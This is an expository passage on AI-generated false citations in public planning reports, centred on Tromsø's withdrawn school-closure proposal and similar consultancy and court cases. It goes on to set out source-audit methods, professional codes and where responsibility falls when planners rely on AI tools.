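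PwC concluded that AI had not affected the proposal, since the council had already decided in 2021 to have fewer and larger schools. This is a convincing explanation of the general direction, but the 2021 resolution did not specify which schools to close. PwC found it unclear what had determined the proposed structure. The working group had spent a long time on a scoring matrix, then dropped it because members found it hard to put numbers on the factors. With no record of how the group weighed one school against another, PwC could not easily rule out that ChatGPT had influenced some of the choices. The logs do not prove that it did, because officials may have asked for its suggestions and ignored them.

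Even if the false sources did not change the proposal, they could also have misled parents who were deciding whether to oppose the closures and what to say. A parent who doubted that larger schools were better might have kept quiet after reading that research supported larger schools.

### The controls that failed

Tromsø adopted a written AI policy in September 2024. It required staff never to assume that AI text was correct and to label any that nobody had reviewed. The municipality announced the policy on its intranet but gave no training in it, and the policy did not list the AI tools staff could use. PwC could not establish whether the policy was in force when the group asked ChatGPT for sources.

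Each author was responsible for checking their own text, but nobody was responsible for the whole. Someone asked in a comment on the working draft whether AI had generated the sources, but nobody followed up. The group began checking the reference list but did not finish after managers brought the deadline forward by two days. Senior managers received the documents on a Friday, and the group presented them to heads of schools and other units the following Monday.

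The group had also listed 21 risks to the project. Several concerned whether people would accept the result, such as local opposition and distrust of the forecasts. The list did not include AI or poor quality control, although the notes of one meeting included a warning that members had to be careful with AI. Looking up 18 references at ten minutes each would have taken three hours.

The municipality stopped the consultation and withdrew the proposal. Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø* reports that the halt was for half a year, and that the director of education stepped down but stayed on as an adviser. The chief executive resigned in the autumn. Giske and colleagues count the resignation among the consequences of the school investigation, but SKUP's *Kommunedirektøren og anbudssaken* (2026), an account of a separate investigation into the municipality's purchasing,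 attributes it to the purchasing affair. SKUP's explanation is probably more accurate, since iTromsø's own list of articles puts the resignation under the purchasing scandal.

PwC said that any new proposal must explain how it weighs the 2021 principles. Tromsø municipality still needs to save money. Hansen and Wingstad (2026) report in *Nå er Tromsø på Robek* that the state took control of the municipality's finances in August 2026, so the county governor must now approve its budgets and loans.

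### Recommendations that outlive their evidence

Consultants and expert panels have made similar mistakes. In August 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a ten-year plan for its schools. CBC News found at least 15 citations in it to works that did not exist. One of these, to a film, matched a made-up example in a university's style guide. A web search for it would have produced a result, so finding a citation online does not prove that the work exists.

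The same province paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a health workforce plan. In November 2025 a local news site, The Independent, found at least four false citations in the plan, some of which named real researchers as authors of papers they had not written. Deloitte stood by its recommendations. A month earlier, it had also stood by the recommendations in its A$440,000 review of how the Australian government penalises welfare recipients, after an academic found invented references and a false quotation from a court judgment in the review. Deloitte refunded part of the fee and published a corrected version with the same recommendations and 127 references instead of 141.

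A Norwegian case from December 2026 shows that this kind of error can happen without AI. *Beklager feil i skolerapporter* (Holmquist, 2026) reports that the consultancy KS Konsulent left text from earlier reports in its analyses of other municipalities' schools. The company apologised and promised better checks, but stood by its recommendations. Copied text can mislead even when it is accurate. If five municipalities each receive a report with the same paragraph about small schools, a sixth may mistake it for five separate findings.

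An author can be right to keep a recommendation after losing some of its sources, because the remaining ones may be enough. But if removing a source would never have changed the recommendation, the recommendation was not based on that source. A public body with such a report should ask the author to show what evidence still supports each recommendation and what evidence would have led to a different one. If no evidence would have, the author had decided before looking at the research, as Tromsø's council partly had in 2021.

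### How far citation errors have fallen

AI tools make citation errors, such as inventing a source or citing a real one that does not support the claim.

Invented sources became less common as models improved. In 2023 William Walters and Esther Isabel Wilder had two versions of ChatGPT write short papers on 42 topics, then checked all 636 citations. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its citations, and the newer GPT-4 had invented 18%. In 2025 Jake Linardon and colleagues asked a later model, GPT-4o, for six literature reviews on mental health. It invented 35 of the 176 sources it cited, or 20%, and made errors in citing about 45% of the real ones. The two studies covered different subjects, so the similar rates for GPT-4 and GPT-4o don't show that progress had stopped.

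Linardon and colleagues also found that GPT-4o invented a larger share of its sources on topics with less research. The share was 6% for depression but nearly 30% for binge eating and for body dysmorphic disorder, which researchers have studied much less. School closures in one Norwegian municipality are a far narrower subject than any of these, so a planner may be most likely to get invented sources on questions where real ones are scarce.

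Tools that search the web can link to pages they have found instead of inventing sources, but a linked page may not support the sentence that cites it. Kevin Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4o with web search on medical questions and reported in 2025 that the cited sources did not support about 30% of its statements.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so a council can't use the results to estimate how often a tool bought in late 2026 makes such errors. The rate is probably much lower, but even a low rate matters in a long report. If a tool gets 1% of its citations wrong, independently of one another, a report with 100 citations has a 63% chance of containing at least one wrong citation.

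A council can measure its own tool's error rate by checking a random sample of citations and counting separately the sources that do not exist and the real sources that do not support the claim. Software can compare references with library records in seconds, so a public body has little excuse for citing a source that does not exist. Checking whether a real source supports a claim takes longer, because a person or an AI model has to read it.

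### How real sources can still be too few

A report has a thin source base when it relies on too few independent, relevant and checkable sources to support its conclusion, even if every citation is real and accurate. Tromsø's knowledge base had this problem as well as the invented references.

Tromsø kommune acknowledged that Norway had little research on school size. Nordahl's 2007 study, the main Norwegian one in the chapter, covered one lower secondary school and the primary schools that sent pupils to it. Pupils from small village schools showed less self-control and motivation, but the chapter rightly warned that the cause might be something about those particular schools. Pupil councils at 22 local primary schools had also sent in comments, and a clear majority of pupils preferred small schools. That is relevant to the decision, but it doesn't show where pupils would learn more.

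The chapter therefore turned to studies from elsewhere and reported that most international reviews put the best size for a school at 600 to 900 pupils. Tromsø's schools had 215 pupils on average, and all had fewer than 500. Such studies may show that a school of 700 does better than one of 1,500 without showing anything about merging two schools of 90. The chapter said that readers should keep this difference in size in mind, but a councillor who remembered only "600 to 900" would have missed it.

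The municipality's overview of research on school size also drew several of its sources from a single earlier review by a consultant at the firm Asplan Viak. The overview names many researchers, but if the consultant overlooked or misread a study, every conclusion drawn from her review may contain the same mistake.

A similar thing happened with costs. iTromsø calculated each school's spending per pupil from the municipality's budgets and pupil numbers. Giske and colleagues say the municipality then put the newspaper's figures into its school report. The figures in the newspaper and the report would therefore have matched, but only because both came from the same calculation.

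Repetition can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a council starts with no view on whether school mergers help pupils, and each study has a 70% chance of reaching the right answer. One study in favour should make the council 70% confident. Three independent studies in favour should make it 0.7³ ÷ (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 93% confident, and twelve should make it more than 99.99% confident. If the twelve are all reports of one study, the council should still be only 70% confident.

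Fluent writing hides how little evidence these reports have. The Tromsø chapter contains several pages of warnings that researchers had not established cause and effect, then describes the municipality's case as built on "solid empirical evidence and best practice". The next passages contain few doubts. Among them is the claim that merging small schools and kindergartens into central units had brought educational and financial gains where the number of children was falling. The plan depended on this claim more than any other, and the source cited for it, "Jørgensen & Hansen, 2019", was one of the seven that did not exist.

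When evidence on a point is missing, a careful human author might leave an awkward gap or write that nobody knows, but a language model can fill the gap with a paragraph as smooth as those around it. Readers then can't tell from the prose which parts lack evidence.

### A source audit, step by step

In this invented example, a town of 30,000 people is considering merging three primary schools of about 90 pupils each. A report to councillors states, "Research consistently shows that merging small primary schools improves pupils' results and cuts running costs by 15%." It gives twelve citations, which an officer checks.

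| Step | What the officer finds | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Two of the publications do not exist | 10 documents |
| Open | One is about class size, not school size | 9 documents |
| Group by origin | Four documents rely on study A, three on study B and two on study C | 3 independent studies |
| Check fit | Only study C concerns a comparable town | 1 comparable study |
| Restate | The evidence supports a smaller saving and no firm claim about results | A weaker claim |

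The officer traces each publication in a library catalogue or on the publisher's website. A mention in another report's reference list is not enough, because that report's author may have copied the reference without seeing the work. If no record turns up, the officer asks the named author or whoever wrote the planning report for a copy before calling the source invented, because old council documents can be real but hard to find.

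The officer opens the source and finds the passage that is supposed to support the claim. A title or summary can mislead, because "size" in a title may refer to class size and "savings" may mean savings that someone hoped to make.

The officer groups the documents by origin, following each one back to its data. Study A's four documents are the original paper, a government guide that quotes it, a consultant's report that quotes the guide and another council's report that quotes the consultant. Study B's team published the same results as a conference paper, a journal article and a book chapter. Study C appears in a paper and a news story. A separate team's reanalysis of study A's data would add some evidence, but less than a new study would.

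To check whether each study fits the local case, the officer lists the differences that could plausibly change the result. Study A, the source of the report's 15% figure, compared American high schools of 600 to 1,500 pupils and did not follow any mergers. Study B found better test results after mergers in a capital city, where pupils could still walk to school. Study C followed four mergers of small primary schools in a town of about the same size. The pupils' average score rose by one point out of 100, with a margin of error of three points either way. Running costs fell by 8%, but extra buses reduced the saving to 5%.

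The officer rewrites the claim to include only what the evidence supports: "Four mergers in a comparable town saved about 5% of running costs, after paying for extra buses. The study could not show whether pupils' results improved. Results did improve after mergers in a capital city, but pupils there had shorter journeys." Four mergers are also too few to predict a fifth with much confidence.

If the three schools cost £3m a year to run, the expected saving falls from £450,000 to £150,000. Councillors might still vote for the merger, but they would be giving up two village schools for a third of the money. The audit shows that the town doesn't know whether the merger would help pupils, so councillors should not vote for it in the belief that research has settled the question.

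An audit of cited sources can't reveal studies that the report omits, so the officer should also search for the best evidence against the claim and put it through the same steps. Suppose she finds a study in which results fell after six mergers in another small town. The report's word "consistently" would then be wrong, even if all twelve of its citations had been sound.

A language model could do much of this work, including the search for contrary evidence. It can look up references, find the relevant passages and check whether documents share data faster than an officer. It can also suggest differences between the towns, though somebody who knows the local roads may think of others. But councillors should decide whether one comparable study is enough to justify closing a school, once they have seen the restated claim.

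At 20 minutes per citation, the officer would need four hours to check these twelve, but 47 hours for the 141 in Deloitte's Australian report. She should start with the claims that would change the decision if they were wrong. In Tromsø, that would have meant checking the sentence about successful mergers before the one about children enjoying outdoor play.

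## What professionals must check, record and refuse

Professional bodies try to prevent failures like those in Tromsø by placing duties on individual members, who can lose their membership for ignoring them. Most of these duties predate current AI tools, so planners often have to work out how they apply to AI.

### Rules for planners

The *Code of Professional Conduct* of Britain's Royal Town Planning Institute (RTPI), in force since February 2023, does not mention AI, but its general duties still apply. Members must work only in areas where they are competent, base their advice on "relevant, reliable and supportable evidence", and never put their names to a report that contradicts their genuine professional opinion. An employer or client cannot waive these duties.

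In *IHBC's 'Professional' CPD Signpost*, Hand, one of the institute's directors, applies the code to AI. He tells planners not to use AI to fill gaps in their expertise, for instance in ecology or flooding, because they may have to defend the work at an appeal. Managers are responsible for what their teams produce, even if they never use AI themselves. The institute has promised a guidance note on ethical AI use. Earlier practice advice from the RTPI left members to decide how, when and whether to use AI tools.

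The examples in the RTPI's *Professional standards guidance note 3* (2024), which covers accuracy, suggest how the institute might treat an unchecked AI draft. One consultant stated that a new house would connect to the main sewer, but other applications for the same road showed that there wasn't one. The institute found a breach because the consultant could easily have checked. Another repeated a client's figures for a farm's livestock and made clear where they came from. Neighbours disputed the figures, but the consultant had not broken the code. Attributing a figure to an AI model probably wouldn't protect a planner in the same way, because a farmer knows how many animals he keeps, whereas a language model may have no source for its figure.

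The American Institute of Certified Planners (AICP, 2005) divides its code into enforceable rules and unenforceable aspirations. Its rule on accuracy forbids planners only from "deliberately" failing to provide accurate information, so someone who carelessly cites an invented study may not have broken it. Testing whether a method suits the situation is only an aspiration, although it is the part of the code most relevant to a model's scope of validity. In August 2024 the American Planning Association's *Planning Ethics and Generative AI* interpreted the code for AI users, advising planners to check outputs systematically, disclose their use of AI "whenever practicable" and not delegate wholesale authority to make decisions.

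### Surveyors, appeals and government analysis

*Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), a Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) standard, contains the most detailed rules. It took effect on 9 March 2026 and covers any AI output that materially affects a surveyor's service, such as a summary she relies on when writing a report. She must record in writing whether the output is reliable enough for its purpose, along with her assumptions, her concerns and whether anything could reduce them. A named surveyor must accept responsibility for using it. If the output isn't usable, the client must receive that conclusion in writing, with reasons.

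Firms that produce many outputs may check random samples instead, but the standard sets no sample size. If a tool gets 1% of valuations wrong, a firm that checks 20 of them has an 18% chance of finding an error.

The Planning Inspectorate's *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence* applies to anyone who submits material to an appeal or examination in England and Wales. They must declare when they have deliberately used AI to draft, summarise or analyse something, or to alter an image. They must also describe how they used it and what they checked, and take responsibility for the content. Each expert in a large case must make a separate declaration. Duck (2026) tells surveyors in *What impact is AI having on planning systems?* that they must also identify the tool, but the current guidance does not require this.

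Councils must send the inspector original documents as well as any AI summaries, so the inspector could still find the letter about bats if a tool had left it out of its summary. The guidance is less helpful on judgement. In a sample declaration, a planning agent states that AI drafted the statement of case but did not make any professional judgements. A statement of case argues that the scheme deserves permission, so a model that drafts one will almost certainly propose some judgements, even if the agent later adopts them.

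*The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the UK government's guide to producing reliable analysis, distinguishes verification, which tests whether an analysis meets its specification, from validation, which tests whether it suits its purpose. A flood model can pass the first test and fail the second if someone uses it to answer the wrong question. Someone independent of the analyst must check every analysis, with more effort where the stakes are higher. Analysts also log assumptions and decisions, recording who made each one, when and why, and who approved it.

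| Rules | Competence | Disclosure | Verification | Sign-off | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTPI | Work only where qualified | No rule on AI | Use reliable evidence | Sign only genuine opinions | Reject contracts that require anything else |
| AICP | Work where competent, or under someone who is | No rule on AI | Do not deliberately give inaccurate information | No specific rule | Reject work that would break the code |
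| Pullinger and Rowlands | Know how AI works and fails | Tell clients in writing beforehand | Record a decision on reliability, or take samples | A named surveyor accepts responsibility | Tell clients if an output is unusable |
| Planning Inspectorate | Follow your own profession's code | Declare substantial use | Check the content and describe the checks | Take responsibility for the content | No specific rule |
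| Government Analysis Function | Bring in experts for complex work | Document methods and known limits | Have someone independent check | Log who approved each decision | Use the logs to support an objection |

None of the professional codes sets an acceptable error rate or specifies which choices belong to elected members. A surveyor could follow the RICS standard, correctly record that a flood map is reliable, and never notice that the supplier had chosen the threshold. The logs in the AQuA Book come closest to preventing this, because an analyst who has to record who approved the threshold will find out if nobody did.

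### Invented cases in *Ayinde*

In June 2025 the High Court explained in *Ayinde v Haringey* what lawyers' duties to the court mean for legal research with AI. A homeless man was challenging Haringey Council's failure to give him temporary housing. His barrister's written argument cited five cases that did not exist. It also stated that the council had to house him while it reviewed his case, when the statute only allowed it to. The council's lawyers couldn't find the cases and asked for copies, but the man's solicitors dismissed the errors as minor.

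Duck attributes the false cases to AI. The barrister denied using it to write her argument, and the judges did not decide whether she had. They concluded that she had either deliberately cited false cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it. In a second claim they considered at the same time, 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The client had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking it.

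The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. Lawyers have the same duty when they rely on AI research done by someone else, just as a solicitor does when relying on a trainee's work. The judges referred lawyers from both cases to their regulators. They decided not to start contempt proceedings against the barrister, partly because she was very junior and there were unanswered questions about who had trained and supervised her. The judges did not think written guidance was enough. They expected heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms to take practical steps to ensure that people check AI research, and warned that courts would ask in future whether they had.

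*Ayinde* is a good model for planning officers, although it does not bind them. An officer who signs a report containing PlanAssist's citations is relying on research she did not do, and her head of planning largely determines whether she has time to check it. False citations can also lead to an award of costs at a planning appeal, since the Planning Inspectorate warns that improper use of AI may count as unreasonable behaviour.

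### Who answers for what

Suppose an AI tool drafts a viability appraisal, which estimates how much affordable housing a developer can afford to include. The tool overestimates building costs, an officer relies on the figure, and the council accepts 10 affordable homes instead of 30. Duck gives a similar example and concludes that existing law does not clearly identify who is at fault. The Law Commission has called this kind of problem a liability gap.

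Moral responsibility is easier to divide, because each party controls something different. If the supplier knew that its cost data were unreliable and hid this, the supplier is at fault. If the manual gave a warning that the analyst didn't read, she is at fault. If the council gave her an hour for the job and no manual, most of the blame moves to the council. If her report explained the problem and the committee relied on the figure anyway, the councillors have to defend that choice. More than one party can be at fault, and the analyst's mistake does not excuse the supplier's.

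Suppliers often escape financial responsibility. Duck cites a 2024 report by the Royal Institute of British Architects as saying that software providers carry no legal liability for inaccurate AI outputs. That claim is too sweeping, because a buyer can negotiate a warranty. Pullinger and Rowlands require firms to ask suppliers in writing about the extent of their liability and about known gaps in their training data. But the minimum list of questions omits how often the tool makes mistakes and what kinds of cases it has been tested on. A firm must record how much practical testing has taken place, but it could comply by recording that there was none. A council should ask for the test results, and its contract should give it the right to run its own tests and be told of any change to the model.

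The commissioning body also decides who checks the work. The AQuA Book names four roles: the commissioner asks for the analysis, the analyst does it, the assurer checks it and the approver signs it off. According to the Government Analysis Function's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the approver usually leads the analyst's team. An analyst who has doubts about a tool may therefore have to raise them with the manager who writes her appraisal and wants the work finished. An assurer from another team can raise the same doubts at less personal risk.

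### From the tool's manual to a signature

A developer wants to build 60 houses and a care home on the edge of the flood-prone town, and an analyst has to advise councillors on the risk. She has a supplier's flood model, which puts every house plot below the council's 5% threshold and the care home at 3%.

She reads the manual before she looks at the scores. The supplier tested the model on river flooding in towns like hers but never on flooding from heavy rain. She compares the site with those limits and finds that 48 of the house plots and the care home fall within them. The other 12 plots lie in a hollow behind a railway embankment, where rainwater collects. Their low scores show only that the river is unlikely to reach them.

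She then looks for omissions, which is easier if she has listed what a complete answer needs before reading the output. Her list includes the road out of the site, which the model does not cover. Council records show that the road has flooded twice since 2000, which matters a great deal to care home residents who cannot walk.

Next she records the choices that the tool made by default:

| Choice | Setting | Who made it | What she does |
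|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each map square | 10 metres | Supplier | Keeps it and notes why |
| Drains with no inspection record | Treated as clear | Supplier | Runs the model both ways and reports any plots that change |
| Threshold for houses | 5% | Councillors | Applies it |
| Threshold for care homes | 5%, copied from houses | Nobody | Returns it to councillors |

The last row contains a reserved choice. Lowering the threshold from 5% to 1% would mean treating a flooded care home as 99 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal, instead of 19. With a score of 3%, the care home passes at the 5% threshold and fails at 1%. The analyst should show councillors both results and ask them to choose the threshold.

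Finally, she decides what she can sign. She can state that the model puts 48 house plots below the council's threshold and that the supplier's tests support using it there, but not that she has verified each score, because she can't see how the model produced it. For the 12 plots in the hollow, she writes that nobody has assessed the risk from rainwater and recommends a survey. She labels her view of the road as a professional opinion and gives her reasons. If the case goes to appeal, an inspector may question her on every sentence, so she should delete any she could defend only by saying it came from the model.

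### When a manager wants all 60 plots cleared

The developer is threatening to leave, and the head of planning tells the analyst to report all 60 plots as low risk. He may not know about the model's limits, so she should start by explaining them and suggesting that the council decide on 48 of the plots now and survey the other 12 within six weeks.

If he still insists, she should write to him setting out the limit, the evidence that the 12 plots fall outside it and what could happen to people living there. She should also ask who will approve using the model beyond its tested scope. Managers often change their answer when asked in writing, because they have to put their name to it. If he doesn't change his, there will be a record that she raised the problem.

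Her manager may honestly disagree with her and sign the report himself, but he may not make her sign it as her own opinion. The RTPI treats a difference of opinion as misconduct only if a planner does not believe what he has written. If the manager is a member, he must also take reasonable steps to see that the department's planning work follows the RTPI's code. In the United States, the AICP addresses this kind of pressure more directly, forbidding its members to pressure other professionals into findings that the evidence does not support. However, the AICP's *Reports on Ethics Case Activity and Requests* for 2017 to 2025 list no sanction for breaking that rule, although several complaints cited it. This may be because planners rarely face such pressure or can rarely prove it.

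Elected members, unlike the analyst, are entitled to take risks on the town's behalf. They may reject her advice and, if they can give lawful reasons, allow houses on the 12 plots before anyone has surveyed them, but they may not have her tell the public that the model has shown those plots to be safe. Professional codes will rarely restrain a councillor who asks for this, since few councillors belong to professional bodies. The analyst can take the matter to the council's monitoring officer, who must report to the council on any proposal that appears likely to break the law. The council must then suspend the proposal until it has considered the report.

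American planners can also ask their professional institute, the AICP, for advice. A member who follows a formal opinion from its ethics committee has a defence against a later charge of misconduct. But the committee aims to answer within 90 days of receiving the facts, which is too slow if the vote is next week. Nobody requested a formal opinion in 2025. Informal advice is quicker but does not bind the institute.

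British members have a heavier duty to report. The RTPI requires them to report to the institute any alleged breach of its code that they become aware of, so a junior officer might have to report her own manager. The code forbids victimising people but does not explain how the institute would protect her. It also forbids members to disclose confidential information unless the law requires it or the party that benefits from the confidence agrees. The AICP, by contrast, allows disclosure to prevent a clear violation of law or substantial injury to the public. A British planner who wants to warn people outside the council should therefore take legal advice first.

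Employment law in Great Britain gives her some protection. It covers workers who reasonably believe that the information they reveal shows a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety, and that revealing it is in the public interest. An employer who dismisses an employee mainly for revealing such information does so unfairly. The conditions are easiest to meet when she tells her employer and much stricter when she tells a journalist. A warning that the council is about to present untested flood land as safe might well qualify, but a general complaint that the model is poor might not. Even if she wins her case, she may spend a year or more without the job. A self-employed consultant may have no protection.

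### Duties without time or access

These rules may leave most of the blame with the planning officer, who has the least power in the process. If PlanAssist let her handle 19 householder applications a week, spending 45 minutes checking each one would cut that to 14. A council that still expects 19 is in effect telling her to skip the checks, whatever its AI policy requires. She also can't compare a case with the tool's limits if the supplier won't disclose them, or recognise a typical failure if nobody has trained her.

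The RICS standard deals with part of this problem by placing duties on firms. They must train staff at least once a year, review their AI risks every quarter and investigate tools before buying them. RICS's *Key elements of the professional standard* places the duty to investigate suppliers on firms that RICS regulates, and RICS does not regulate most councils. A chartered surveyor who works for one of these councils must still decide whether an output is reliable, but RICS does not require her employer to get the information she needs.

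To help its officers meet their professional duties, a council should allow time for checking in their caseloads and name an independent assurer. It should also give officers the model's manual, its test results and a way to run it with different settings. If the council can't get these from a supplier, it should restrict the model to work that officers can check without them, such as reading old maps.

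Individual duties still matter in a badly run council, because they give an officer grounds for refusal that do not depend on her manager's approval. She may not be able to get the test results or another six weeks, but she can still sign a written statement that nobody has shown the model to work on these 12 plots.
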